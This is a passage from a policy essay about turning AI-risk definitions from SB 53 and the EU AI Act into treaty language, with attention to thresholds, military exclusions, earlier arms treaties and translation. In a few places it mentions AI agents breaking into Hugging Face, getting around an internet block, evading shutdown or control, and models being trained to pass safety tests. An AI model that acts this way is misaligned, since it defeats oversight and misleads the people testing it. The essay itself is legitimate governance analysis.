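A treaty can use the casualty figure because officials can count the dead without consulting any country's law. It should add up victims across borders, so that an attack that killed 30 people in France and 25 in Belgium would exceed the threshold. "Serious injury" needs a definition, and states already use one in the aviation rules of Annex 13. It includes any injury that requires more than 48 hours in hospital, if the stay starts within seven days of the injury, and any broken bone except simple fractures of the fingers, toes or nose. SB 53 leaves open whether a survivor with a broken arm counts, but under the Annex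 13 definition they would.

The damage figure is harder to transfer to a treaty because exchange rates move. Suppose a cyberattack in India destroys equipment worth 90 billion rupees. At 85 rupees to the dollar, the loss is $1.06 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion threshold. At 95, it is $947 million, which doesn't. Transport treaties already address this problem. The Montreal Convention of 1999, for example, states the limits on airlines' liability in Special Drawing Rights, a unit the International Monetary Fund values from a basket of currencies. It also provides for a review of the limits every five years to keep up with inflation.

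Even with a common currency unit, local prices differ. If a large hospital costs $1.2 billion to replace in Switzerland and $300 million in India, an attack that destroys one Swiss hospital exceeds the threshold, but one that destroys three Indian hospitals doesn't. Poorer countries could reasonably object. States also dispute the cost of damage. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor crashed in northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and eventually accepted C$3 million.

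SB 53's list of crimes would not work in a treaty because criminal codes differ. In California, emptying thousands of bank accounts would be theft if a human did it, so a model that did it would meet that part of the definition. German law limits theft to movable physical things. A German court held in 1899 that electricity was not such a thing, and the legislature created a separate offence for taking it. Draining bank accounts by manipulating a computer is computer fraud in Germany, and computer fraud isn't on the list. The same €1.5 billion loss could therefore count as a catastrophe in one country but not in another.

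Negotiators can avoid this by describing acts. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001 describes conduct such as entering a computer system "without right" and obliges each party to make it a crime. "Without right" still depends partly on local law, but much less than "theft" does. A list of acts could also leave out intention, which would help because nobody can establish a model's state of mind.

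Treaties already define chemical and biological weapons, but none defines radiological weapons, although the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on them in 1979. SB 53's exclusion for public information raises a more practical problem, because governments block different parts of the internet. A paper that anyone in Canada can download may be unavailable in Iran, so a treaty would have to specify which country decides whether it is public.

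### From developers to states

However clearly it is defined, "frontier developer" does not work as a treaty term, because the statute imposes duties on developers, while a treaty binds states. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a well-tested solution. In the copy published online by NTI, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the convention's duties fall on "Each State Party" and extend to places under the state's "jurisdiction or control". *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*, from the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention, adds that toxic chemicals have many peaceful applications, so member states must also control what happens to them at home.

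The same wording would work for AI models, though a single project can involve several states. A company might have its headquarters in the United States, its researchers in London and its training cluster in the United Arab Emirates. This overlap would help enforce a ban, because any of the three governments could stop the project. A duty to report would need a rule about which government files the report, since each might assume another had filed it.

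### The European definition

The EU's definition of systemic risk also depends on European institutions, although it has no crimes or dollar amounts to convert. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act requires the risk to have "a significant impact on the Union market", and a treaty with the United States and China could not keep that wording. Changing "the Union market" to "the world market" would exclude a disaster in a small country, so drafters would do better to delete the market condition.

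The phrase "fundamental rights" would also be difficult to use in a treaty. Within the EU, it refers to a charter that binds the member states when they apply EU law. China has signed but not ratified the main UN covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has done the same with the covenant on economic and social rights. Negotiators could narrow the phrase to rights that all the parties have accepted, but it would then leave out much of what the European definition was meant to protect.

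A treaty could reuse the references to public health, safety and security and the requirement that the risk can spread at scale, though these would be as vague in a treaty as they are in domestic law. A treaty that used the term "high-impact capabilities" would need somebody to record what the most advanced models can do, including models that a foreign government keeps secret.

Article 3 defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Using this definition in a treaty would improve on the Californian text, because SB 53's phrase "material risk" does not make clear that severity counts as well as probability.

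### What makes vague wording workable at home

The European text works despite its vagueness because officials and judges can clarify what it means. The Commission does so through guidelines. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists five sets on the AI Act, one in draft, that the Commission published between February 2025 and July 2026. If a company disputes an interpretation, the Court of Justice makes the final decision for all 27 member states.

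According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may also require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance, with fines for misleading answers. If that information is insufficient, *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate the model itself. The Commission may also appoint independent experts and ask for the source code. Before these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the office could only engage with developers informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

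The Commission can also use delegated acts to change the compute threshold and, according to the AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 51, to add benchmarks.

California has fewer of these institutions than the EU, but its courts have authority over every developer it regulates. The nearest equivalent between states, the International Court of Justice, can hear a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China and Russia don't accept the court's general jurisdiction either. All three could accept it for a single treaty, but powerful states have rarely done so on matters of security.

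Inspection powers are also weaker between states. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection in another party's territory, but no party has used this power, partly because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the government that requested it. The European Commission takes no comparable diplomatic risk when it writes to a company.

Amending a treaty is usually slow, since changes normally bind only the states that ratify them. Some treaties avoid this for technical details. Parties to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer can vote by a two-thirds majority, subject to further conditions, to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even the states that voted against them. Negotiators can therefore build a substitute for each of these domestic institutions, but each substitute requires a government to give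 up some control, which it has not agreed to do just by accepting SB 53's wording.

### Governments outside the definitions

SB 53 excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", as does the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a defence contract required a company to keep a test's results secret, the company might not have to tell California about an incident during that test.

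New York's act also exempts universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, and the Empire AI consortium, a partnership that runs a shared supercomputer for the state's research institutions.

California and New York had little choice about the federal exclusion, because the US Constitution prevents a state from regulating the operations of the national government. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that government uses of AI are hard to define. A similar exclusion would still seriously weaken a treaty. Suppose an intelligence agency releases an AI agent to disrupt a rival's military network, and the agent spreads to hospitals, where 60 patients die. The agency's lawyers say that domestic law authorised the operation. If each party could exclude activity that is lawful under its own law, any government could exempt an operation from the ban by authorising it.

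The EU had more freedom and also left out military uses. *Article 2* of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private company is responsible. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must comply, and a military system becomes subject to the law if police later use it for ordinary policing.

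Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators settled the exception late in their talks, and warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security. For example, an intelligence service might use a tool to find foreign spies and later use it to help the police find a murderer. The tool would be exempt if it were used only to find spies, but using it in the murder case would bring it under the act.

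The wording also refers only to AI systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk concern models, so a lawyer could argue that the duties still cover a general-purpose model trained for an army. Even then, they would rarely apply, because they begin when a provider first supplies a model on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities, but a defence ministry that trains a model for itself doesn't supply it to anyone.

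The recital explaining the EU's exclusion of military AI is more useful to a treaty negotiator than the exclusion itself, because it describes public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. The EU's legislators thus left the regulation of military AI to treaties. But the only binding treaty on AI so far, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security interests.

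The domestic definitions leave out some of the cases a treaty would most need to cover, namely AI programmes run by or for armed forces and intelligence agencies. They do cover others, because private companies built the most capable models known to the public, and the definitions apply to those companies when they sell to civilians. A treaty limited to civilian AI would therefore restrain a great deal at first, but it would also give governments an incentive to move the riskiest projects into defence ministries, where rivals would find them harder to inspect.

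Deleting the exclusions would create its own drafting problem. Nobody has to ask whether 60 deaths are acceptable when a company's model contributes to them, but armies can kill people lawfully in war. An autonomous air-defence system could shoot down a troop transport and kill 60 soldiers without breaking the laws of war, so a ban that relied on SB 53's casualty figure might cover many ordinary weapons. Drafters would need to distinguish those weapons from the dangers they want to prohibit, which California did not have to do.

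### How earlier treaties define what they ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem, because many chemicals that can kill also have industrial uses. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" are consistent with that purpose. A waterworks can therefore hold chlorine to treat water, but the same chlorine would be a chemical weapon if someone put it in a bomb. A waterworks with a hundred times as much chlorine as it could use would have to justify the excess.

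The treaty also has three schedules of listed chemicals, which guide declarations and inspections but don't limit the ban. The criteria for Schedule 1 include whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon and how closely its structure resembles that of chemicals already listed (OPCW, 2019). In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't listed in any schedule. The attack was still a use of chemical weapons because its purpose was to poison people. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

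This combination is attractive for AI. A broad ban could cover any model built or adapted to help with mass killing, and an annex of compute thresholds and tests could direct inspectors to the places most likely to have such models. The ban would cover a model of this kind even if it were distilled and too small to meet any threshold, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichok.

The analogy with chemical weapons fails for loss of control, because hardly anyone intends it. A company that trains a superintelligent model to cure cancer has a peaceful purpose, so a ban based on purpose would permit the project however likely the model was to escape. Inspectors can also compare a stock of chlorine with the amount a town needs to treat its water, but they have no equivalent check for AI, because the same model may both write software and design a toxin.

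Exceptions based on purpose can also cause long disputes. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a fentanyl-based aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties did not decide until 2021, by majority vote and over Russia's opposition, that using such aerosols is inconsistent with law enforcement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, forbids most of its parties to manufacture or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices" without defining any of those terms. The words "other nuclear explosive devices" extend the ban to devices with peaceful purposes, such as digging a canal, which work in much the same way as bombs. A ban that applies regardless of purpose is closer to what a treaty on uncontrollable AI would require. The main term the treaty does define is "nuclear-weapon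 State", meaning one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which leaves almost no room for dispute about which states qualify.

The missing definitions have mattered less than one might expect. The treaty doesn't specify whether a state has begun to "manufacture" a bomb when it machines one component or only when it assembles the whole device. The International Atomic Energy Agency didn't need to decide this in Iran's case, because its board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement, a separate and far more detailed text that requires Iran to account for its nuclear material. The agency also uses numbers that aren't in the treaty, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb.

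The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 likewise forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" without defining an explosion. The nuclear powers had disagreed about whether to allow very small explosions and accepted a text that states no minimum size. The US government reads the text as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, and has accused Russia of conducting such tests. Instruments can detect most militarily useful tests but can miss the smallest, which are the ones in dispute. The treaty has never entered into force, mainly because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

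An exact number would not necessarily have prevented that dispute. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but they were estimating the size of the explosions from seismic waves, and scientists disagreed about how to do that. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two governments agreed on better ways to measure the explosions.

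The Council of Europe's convention defines its subject carefully and leaves the duties loose, the opposite of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Council of Europe (2024) explains in its commentary that the drafters took this definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to help harmonise terminology. The EU's act and SB 53 use nearly the same words. The definition is the best example of AI wording that works in both domestic law and a treaty, although China took no part in negotiating the convention.

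However, the definition covers a spam filter as well as the largest language model, so states could accept it without deciding which systems are dangerous. According to the commentary, it is also "not meant to give universal meaning" to the term. Parties have broad discretion over how they address the risks from private AI. They must address them, but may either apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the convention's treatment of public and private actors partly to its negotiation within the Council of Europe.

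### Does a treaty need precise definitions?

These precedents show that a treaty can work without defining its central terms. About 190 states belong to a treaty that doesn't define a nuclear weapon. The precedents also weaken the argument that campaigners could build on domestic law, because these treaties never owed their effectiveness to a well-defined term. The precision that mattered was usually in schedules, safeguards agreements and measurement protocols, which technical staff could apply and sometimes revise.

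A good objection is that undefined terms worked for nuclear weapons because almost everyone agreed on the clear cases. A nuclear explosion can destroy a city, and engineers know fairly well which materials make one possible. There may be no comparable event that shows superintelligence has arrived. An AI treaty could therefore hardly leave "superintelligence" loosely defined, though it could do so with "AI system" without much harm.

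How precise a treaty limit must be depends on how many real projects will be close to it and whether rivals can see them. Few states have had a partly built nuclear bomb, but if AI companies keep improving their models every few months, several companies will be near any capability limit at the same time, and each of their governments will have a reason to interpret the limit loosely. An AI ban would therefore need more detail than the Non-Proliferation Treaty contains, though the detail could go in an annex.

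### An illustrative clause

The following text is illustrative and doesn't come from any treaty or official draft. It keeps the parts of SB 53 that carry over to a treaty and puts the technical detail in annexes.

> 1. No Party shall operate a covered model, except to test it, until the model has passed the tests in Annex B. Each Party shall hold every person and public body under its jurisdiction or control, including its armed forces, to the same rule.
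> 2. A covered model is an AI model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counted under Annex A.
> 3. A model fails if, with its safeguards removed, it (a) enables people without specialist training to complete a harmless task that stands in for making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or (b) keeps running after its operator orders it to stop.
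> 4. A Technical Council shall conduct the tests. It may amend the annexes by a two-thirds vote, and an amendment binds every Party after 90 days.

The clause bans operating a model until it passes testing, because a ban only on models that failed would reward a government for never testing. It omits the list of crimes and the figure for property damage, which makes it easier to apply in different countries but narrower. For example, a model that could wipe out a country's bank records without injuring anyone would pass.

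| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can coverage be known in advance? | Partly | A developer can forecast compute but not the test result |
| Is coverage simple to determine? | Fairly | The pass marks settle most cases once the annexes exist |
| Can outsiders check it? | Poorly without inspections | Nobody can test a model that a government hides |
| Does the wording mean the same to every party? | Mostly | It uses no currency or criminal code, but "operate" and "control" could cause disputes |

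At $2 a chip-hour, a developer would spend about $112 million on computing to reach the threshold before learning whether it could use the model. The Technical Council could reduce this uncertainty by publishing practice tests and examining partly trained models, but developers might then train their models to pass the tests without making them safer.

The clause has other limits when applied to familiar cases. The compute threshold would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, the mixture-of-experts model and possibly a dangerous distilled model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have failed the shutdown test because of the breach alone, since nobody had ordered them to stop before they attacked. A test of whether a model leaves its assigned computers would cover that conduct. But many models built to find security flaws, including some that companies use for defence, might also fail that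 test when their safeguards are removed.

Outside checking remains the most serious problem, and better wording would do little to solve it. The Council could test a commercial model on the developer's servers, but testing a military one would require a government to admit foreign experts to a military data centre and let them probe its most valuable system. Removing the reference to armed forces would make the clause much easier to sign, but it would also let any party keep running a model that had failed the tests by putting it under the command of its defence ministry.

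## Whether the terms keep their meaning in translation

Treaties negotiated at the United Nations are usually authentic in six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Each authentic text is legally binding, so a Chinese official who follows the Chinese wording is applying the treaty itself, not a translation. The terms of an AI treaty would therefore have to mean the same thing in every language as well as in every legal system.

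### The rule for texts that differ

Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, deals with this problem. The Law Council of Australia's *Navigating the complexities of language and cultural interpretation in international law* summarises it. Each authentic text has equal authority, unless the parties agree in advance that one will prevail. Interpreters presume that a term means the same in all the texts. If they find a difference, they first try the ordinary methods of interpretation, such as looking at the context and the drafting history. If the difference remains, they adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

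The International Court of Justice used the rule to decide part of *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (2001). Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for murder, and officials had not told them in time that they could ask the German consulate for help. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. On 3 March the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter alive until the court gave judgment, but Arizona executed him the same day.

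Whether the United States had broken a binding order depended on one verb in Article 41 of the statute of the International Court of Justice. In the English text, the court may indicate measures that "ought to be taken", but in the French these are measures that "doivent être prises", or must be taken (both texts are reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1973). The United States argued that "ought" made the order a recommendation. The court looked to the purpose of its statute, which is to let it settle disputes with binding decisions. It could not do so if one side were free to destroy the subject of the dispute before the judgment, so it held that its provisional orders are binding, as *International Court of Justice Rules in Favor of Germany* reports. The two verbs dated from 1920, when diplomats drafted the statute of the court's predecessor, so the difference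 had gone unresolved for 81 years.

The purpose of a court's statute is fairly easy to agree on, but an AI treaty's purpose might be harder to settle. Suppose the treaty's preamble commits the parties to keep AI under human control and to share the benefits of AI development. A government defending a borderline model would cite the second aim and its rival would cite the first, so each could claim that its own language version served the treaty's purpose.

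Some scholars doubt that Article 33 provides much certainty even in less contentious cases. Martino's *Determining Indeterminacy* calls the result a "mere veneer of certainty". The World Trade Organization's agreements are authentic in English, French and Spanish, and Condon's *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports* finds that practice there diverges significantly from the rule. *Article 37*, a commentary on the language clause of the UN Watercourses Convention, says that tribunals often favour the clearer text or the one in the language they know best. An arbitrator with good English and poor Chinese could therefore give the English text more weight without meaning to.

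The United States and China are each unlikely to let the text in the other's language prevail, although having one prevailing text would be simpler. Their trade agreement of January 2020 makes the English and Chinese texts equally authentic.

### A law in 24 languages

The EU's AI Act is already a test of whether AI definitions keep their meaning in translation, because its 24 language versions are equally binding. Yesiltuna (2026) calls this equality a "legal fiction" that the EU needs in order to apply its law uniformly. The table compares three of the act's main terms in four of these versions.

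| English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| systemic risk | risque systémique | systemisches Risiko | riesgo sistémico |
| high-impact capabilities | capacités à fort impact | Fähigkeiten mit hoher Wirkkraft | capacidades de gran impacto |
| reasonably foreseeable | raisonnablement prévisible | vernünftigerweise vorhersehbar | razonablemente previsible |

These translations match closely. The main difficulty with "systemic risk" is the same in every language, because EU financial law already uses the term for the danger that a large part of the banking system will fail. The AI Act avoids confusion by giving the term its own definition. It also defines "high-impact capabilities", so developers don't have to rely on the translated phrase alone. The Swedish version literally means something like "capacity with a high degree of influence", which sounds odd, but a Swedish developer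 can follow the definition and compare its model with the most advanced ones.

"Reasonably foreseeable" has no definition of its own, so its meaning could depend on local law even when the translation is exact. French courts, for example, limit damages to foreseeable losses for breach of contract but not for accidents. The EU's Court of Justice prevents this for EU terms by giving them a single meaning independent of national law.

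Elsewhere in the act, the translators made mistakes, some of them serious. In September 2025 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, circulated corrections to nine language versions in *Legislative Acts and Other Instruments* (2025). Three later sets of corrections brought the number of corrected versions to at least 11 of the 24. The Council's April 2026 corrections only fix numbering in the Spanish and Dutch texts, but other corrections change who or what the law covers.

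The worst error was a missing "nicht" ("not") in the German definition of a biometric categorisation system. The act excludes a function that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A shopping app that sorts faces by shape so that customers can try on glasses might qualify. Without the "nicht", the German definition covered only such ancillary functions. This matters because Article 5 bans biometric categorisation that infers people's race, religion or political opinions. The ban began to apply in February 2025, but the EU didn't publish the correction until October, so the German text of the ban relied on a reversed definition for eight months.

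German also shows how a familiar word can mislead. The act distinguishes a deployer, who uses an AI system, from an operator, a wider term that also covers the system's developer. The German text translates "deployer" as *Betreiber*, which ordinarily means "operator", and "operator" as *Akteur*. In a transitional rule on high-risk systems already on the market, the translators wrote *Betreiber* where the English has "operators". Read literally, the German rule applied to a hospital that used a diagnostic system but not to the company that made it. According to Yesiltuna, the Italian text borrows the English word "deployer" because Italian has no native equivalent. The borrowed word avoids this confusion.

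The Hungarian version called a serious incident a *súlyos váratlan esemény*, literally a "serious unexpected event". A developer that had predicted a failure before releasing its model could have argued that the failure wasn't unexpected and so didn't have to be reported. The corrected text uses *incidens*. The Czech version put the duty to keep a high-risk system's logs on its users instead of its provider until the Council of the European Union corrected it in March 2026.

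In two recitals and an annex, the Slovenian version of the act translated "high-impact capabilities", the act's central term for the most capable models, as "capabilities with high efficiency". Efficiency has little to do with impact, because a small model that runs on a phone is efficient without being dangerous. The Council of the European Union's corrections of December 2025 replace the phrase with one that means "great impact". But the same document also rewrites a sentence of recital 111 to correct other words, and the new sentence still contains the old phrase.

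The document also corrects the Slovenian definition of a general-purpose model, which had required "significant general usefulness" where the English requires "significant generality". A speech-to-text model could be useful to almost everyone while doing only one thing well, so the mistake might have meant the definition covered models that the act was supposed to leave out.

### What a shared court adds

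These errors did less harm than they might have, because no one may rely on a single language version of an EU law. When versions differ, the Court of Justice compares them and interprets the provision by its purpose and its place in the legislation. It did so in *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969), a case about cheap butter for people on welfare. The German text required the coupon to show the recipient's name, while other versions only required it to refer to an individual. Erich Stauder objected to showing shopkeepers his name. The court chose the less burdensome reading because it was enough to prevent abuse, and ruled that the scheme could not be stricter in one country than in another.

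A judge who compared the German definition of biometric categorisation with any other language version would quickly have noticed the missing "not". A company that has read the law only in its own language is still in a difficult position, and few small firms can afford to compare all 24 versions. But national courts can refer such questions to the Court of Justice, whose answers bind them all.

The EU can also correct its texts quickly once somebody notices a mistake. The Council gave member states eight days to comment on the September corrections and three days to comment on the December ones. Correcting a treaty is slower. Under Article 79 of the Vienna Convention, the depositary, usually a government or the UN Secretary-General, notifies the parties of a proposed correction and sets a time limit for objections. If a party objects, the error stays until the states resolve their disagreement.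 A government that benefited from a missing "not" could therefore block the correction, at least for a while.

A treaty would be shorter than the AI Act, which has about 80,000 words, and translators would have to produce only five further versions instead of 23. The illustrative clause has fewer than 200 words, so negotiators could check every word in all six languages. Plain mistakes would probably be less common in such a text than disputes over words that each side had chosen on purpose.

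### English and Chinese

Translation between English and Chinese can go wrong in three ways. One language may have no word for an idea, or it may have one word where the other has two. The governments may also choose different words because they disagree. The table gives the usual Chinese equivalents of the terms an AI treaty would probably need.

| English | Usual Chinese | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
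| safety, security | *anquan* (安全) for both | Doesn't separate accidents from attacks |
| frontier AI | *qianyan* (前沿) AI | Little, though neither word sets a limit |
| catastrophic | *zainanxing* (灾难性) | Not a grade in Chinese accident law |
| material risk | *zhongda* (重大), "major", or *shizhixing* (实质性), "substantive" | The translator has to choose |
| loss of control | *shikong* (失控) | Close match |
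| evading control | *taobi kongzhi* (逃避控制) | Suggests an attempt to escape |

The Chinese term *anquan* is the hardest to translate. English speakers in AI policy use "safety" mainly for protection against accidents and unintended model behavior, and "security" for protection against thieves and attackers. Chinese authorities use *anquan* for both, and their official English titles translate it as "safety" in the AI Safety Governance Framework and "security" in the Cybersecurity Law.

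In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by the United States, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The Chinese title translates "safe" as *anquan* and "secure" as *kekao*, which ordinarily means "reliable". A model that never crashes is reliable even if its weights are easy to steal. The difference in meaning did no harm in this case because the resolution is not binding.

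Because *anquan* can mean both safety and security, it could cause problems in a treaty that required each party to ensure the *anquan* of its most capable models. A government might post soldiers around its data centres, never test how its models behave, and argue that it had complied. Drafters can avoid this by describing the specific duty, such as preventing unauthorised copying or testing whether a model stops when instructed to. German also has only one word, *Sicherheit*, for both ideas. The German version of the definition of systemic risk lists *Sicherheit* and *öffentliche Sicherheit* where the English has "safety" and "public security".

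"Frontier" is much easier to translate. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, China, the United States, the EU and 26 other countries described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included some narrow systems with dangerous abilities. The declaration is a political statement, so it has no authentic texts in the sense of Article 33, but it is evidence that China can accept the concept. In any language, the definition has the same weakness as the EU's "high-impact capabilities", because it compares models with each other without measuring how dangerous they are.

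*Zainanxing*, the ordinary Chinese word for "catastrophic", has no legal threshold. A translator might instead choose "particularly serious", the top grade in China's accident regulation, because it is an official term that looks equivalent. That grade begins at 30 deaths, so a Chinese safety official who saw it in a treaty might assume the domestic figure instead of California's 50 casualties.

Sometimes the English itself is ambiguous. In SB 53, for example, "material" has one sense for a risk and another for a contribution to harm. A Chinese translator would probably write *zhongda* for the risk and *shizhixing* for the contribution. *Zhongda* emphasises seriousness, so a Chinese reader could conclude that a risk's severity counts as well as its probability, which SB 53 leaves open.

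The English and Chinese terms could lead to opposite results. *Shikong* describes a condition without implying who caused it, and Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car. "Evading" implies that the model did something to get away. Suppose a treaty banned models that were liable to "evade control" in English and liable to *shikong* in Chinese. If a fault in a data centre regularly left engineers unable to stop a harmless translation model, the Chinese text would seem to cover the model, but the English text wouldn't, because the model had evaded nothing. If an agent got around a block on internet access while its developer could still have shut it down at any time, the English text would probably cover it and the Chinese text might not.

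Article 33 would help with the translation model, since the purpose of an AI treaty would not be to ban faulty wiring. It would help less with the agent, which resembles those that broke into Hugging Face. Governments might dispute whether such an escape already counts as a loss of control, so the treaty's purpose could support either text. SB 53 uses both phrases in English, "evading the control" for risks and "loss of control" for incidents. Negotiators could also put both in a treaty and describe each.

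### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China provided an example in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' English statements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about "SI incidents". A day later, China's State Council announced the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two passages are otherwise nearly identical, but the White House expected the next exchange "by November" and the State Council "in November", so a meeting in late October would fit only the White House's wording.

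Both statements were in English, so mistranslation can't explain the difference. Chinese also has an established term for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), which the government could have used. President Trump promotes "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The newspaper also reports the White House's claim that the two leaders agreed to use the new term.

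China's foreign ministry was more careful. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes a statement that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not commit it to adopting the term. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term, and China neither confirmed nor denied this. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that two days after the State Council's announcement, the ministry's spokesman was still referring to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

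The two governments agreed on a dialogue despite their disagreement over the name, which is a minor inconvenience for a forum that only exchanges views. They seem to have the same technology in mind. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities as possible subjects, and nothing in China's wording excludes them.

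Differences in what a term means would be a serious problem in a ban. The Future of Life Institute reserves "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, but the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A treaty that prohibited "developing super intelligence" could forbid a handful of future projects under the institute's definition, or every AI company's ordinary work under the White House's. The definition also affects which incidents the communication channel covers. The breach of Hugging Face was an "SI incident" if SI means AI in general, but not if it means a system that surpasses all humans.

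The United States and China have a long history of signing texts that each side reads differently. In the English text of their communiqué establishing diplomatic relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认), which can also mean "recognise". American officials told Congress that they regarded the English text as binding. The difference in wording let both governments proceed without settling their disagreement, which a more accurate translation would not have resolved.

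### What numbers avoid

Numerical thresholds largely avoid the problem of terms that have no equivalent in another language. A treaty that covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations doesn't need a Chinese or Arabic word for "frontier". Chinese ministries have already used this figure in their draft export controls.

Numbers are also much less ambiguous than words, though they can still be misprinted. The Council's corrections of September 2025 include the EU's compute threshold in the Irish, Slovak and Swedish versions. The words around the figure stay the same, so the error was apparently in how the exponent was printed. Without its superscript, 10^25 becomes 1025, which anyone who knows the subject would recognise as far too low. The same reader could easily overlook a missing "not" in a long definition.

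The words next to a number need more care. A translator might render "more than 50" people with the common Chinese expression *yishang* (以上), which dictionaries often translate as "more than" or "above". But under Article 1259 of China's Civil Code, *yishang* includes the number itself. An attack that killed exactly 50 people would then be covered by the Chinese text but not the English. For amounts above a number, the code uses *chaoguo* (超过).

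Translators also have to decide who counts as "seriously injured". The obvious Chinese equivalent is *zhongshang* (重伤), which has a detailed official standard in criminal cases. Under that standard, a simple broken arm is usually a minor injury, whereas the aviation rules in Annex 13 treat it as serious. If an incident killed 20 people and left 35 with simple broken arms, the total of dead and seriously injured would be 55 under the aviation definition and usually 20 under the Chinese one. Negotiators could prevent this discrepancy by writing the definition of serious injury into the treaty in every language.

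Numbers make policy disagreements visible, though they don't remove them. The EU's limit of 10^25 operations and California's limit of 10^26 are plainly different in any language. Two governments that disagree about which AI is dangerous can both sign a text about "super intelligence" or "AI incidents" and continue to disagree. If they first had to agree on a number of operations or casualties, they would know exactly what they had accepted, but they might not sign at all.
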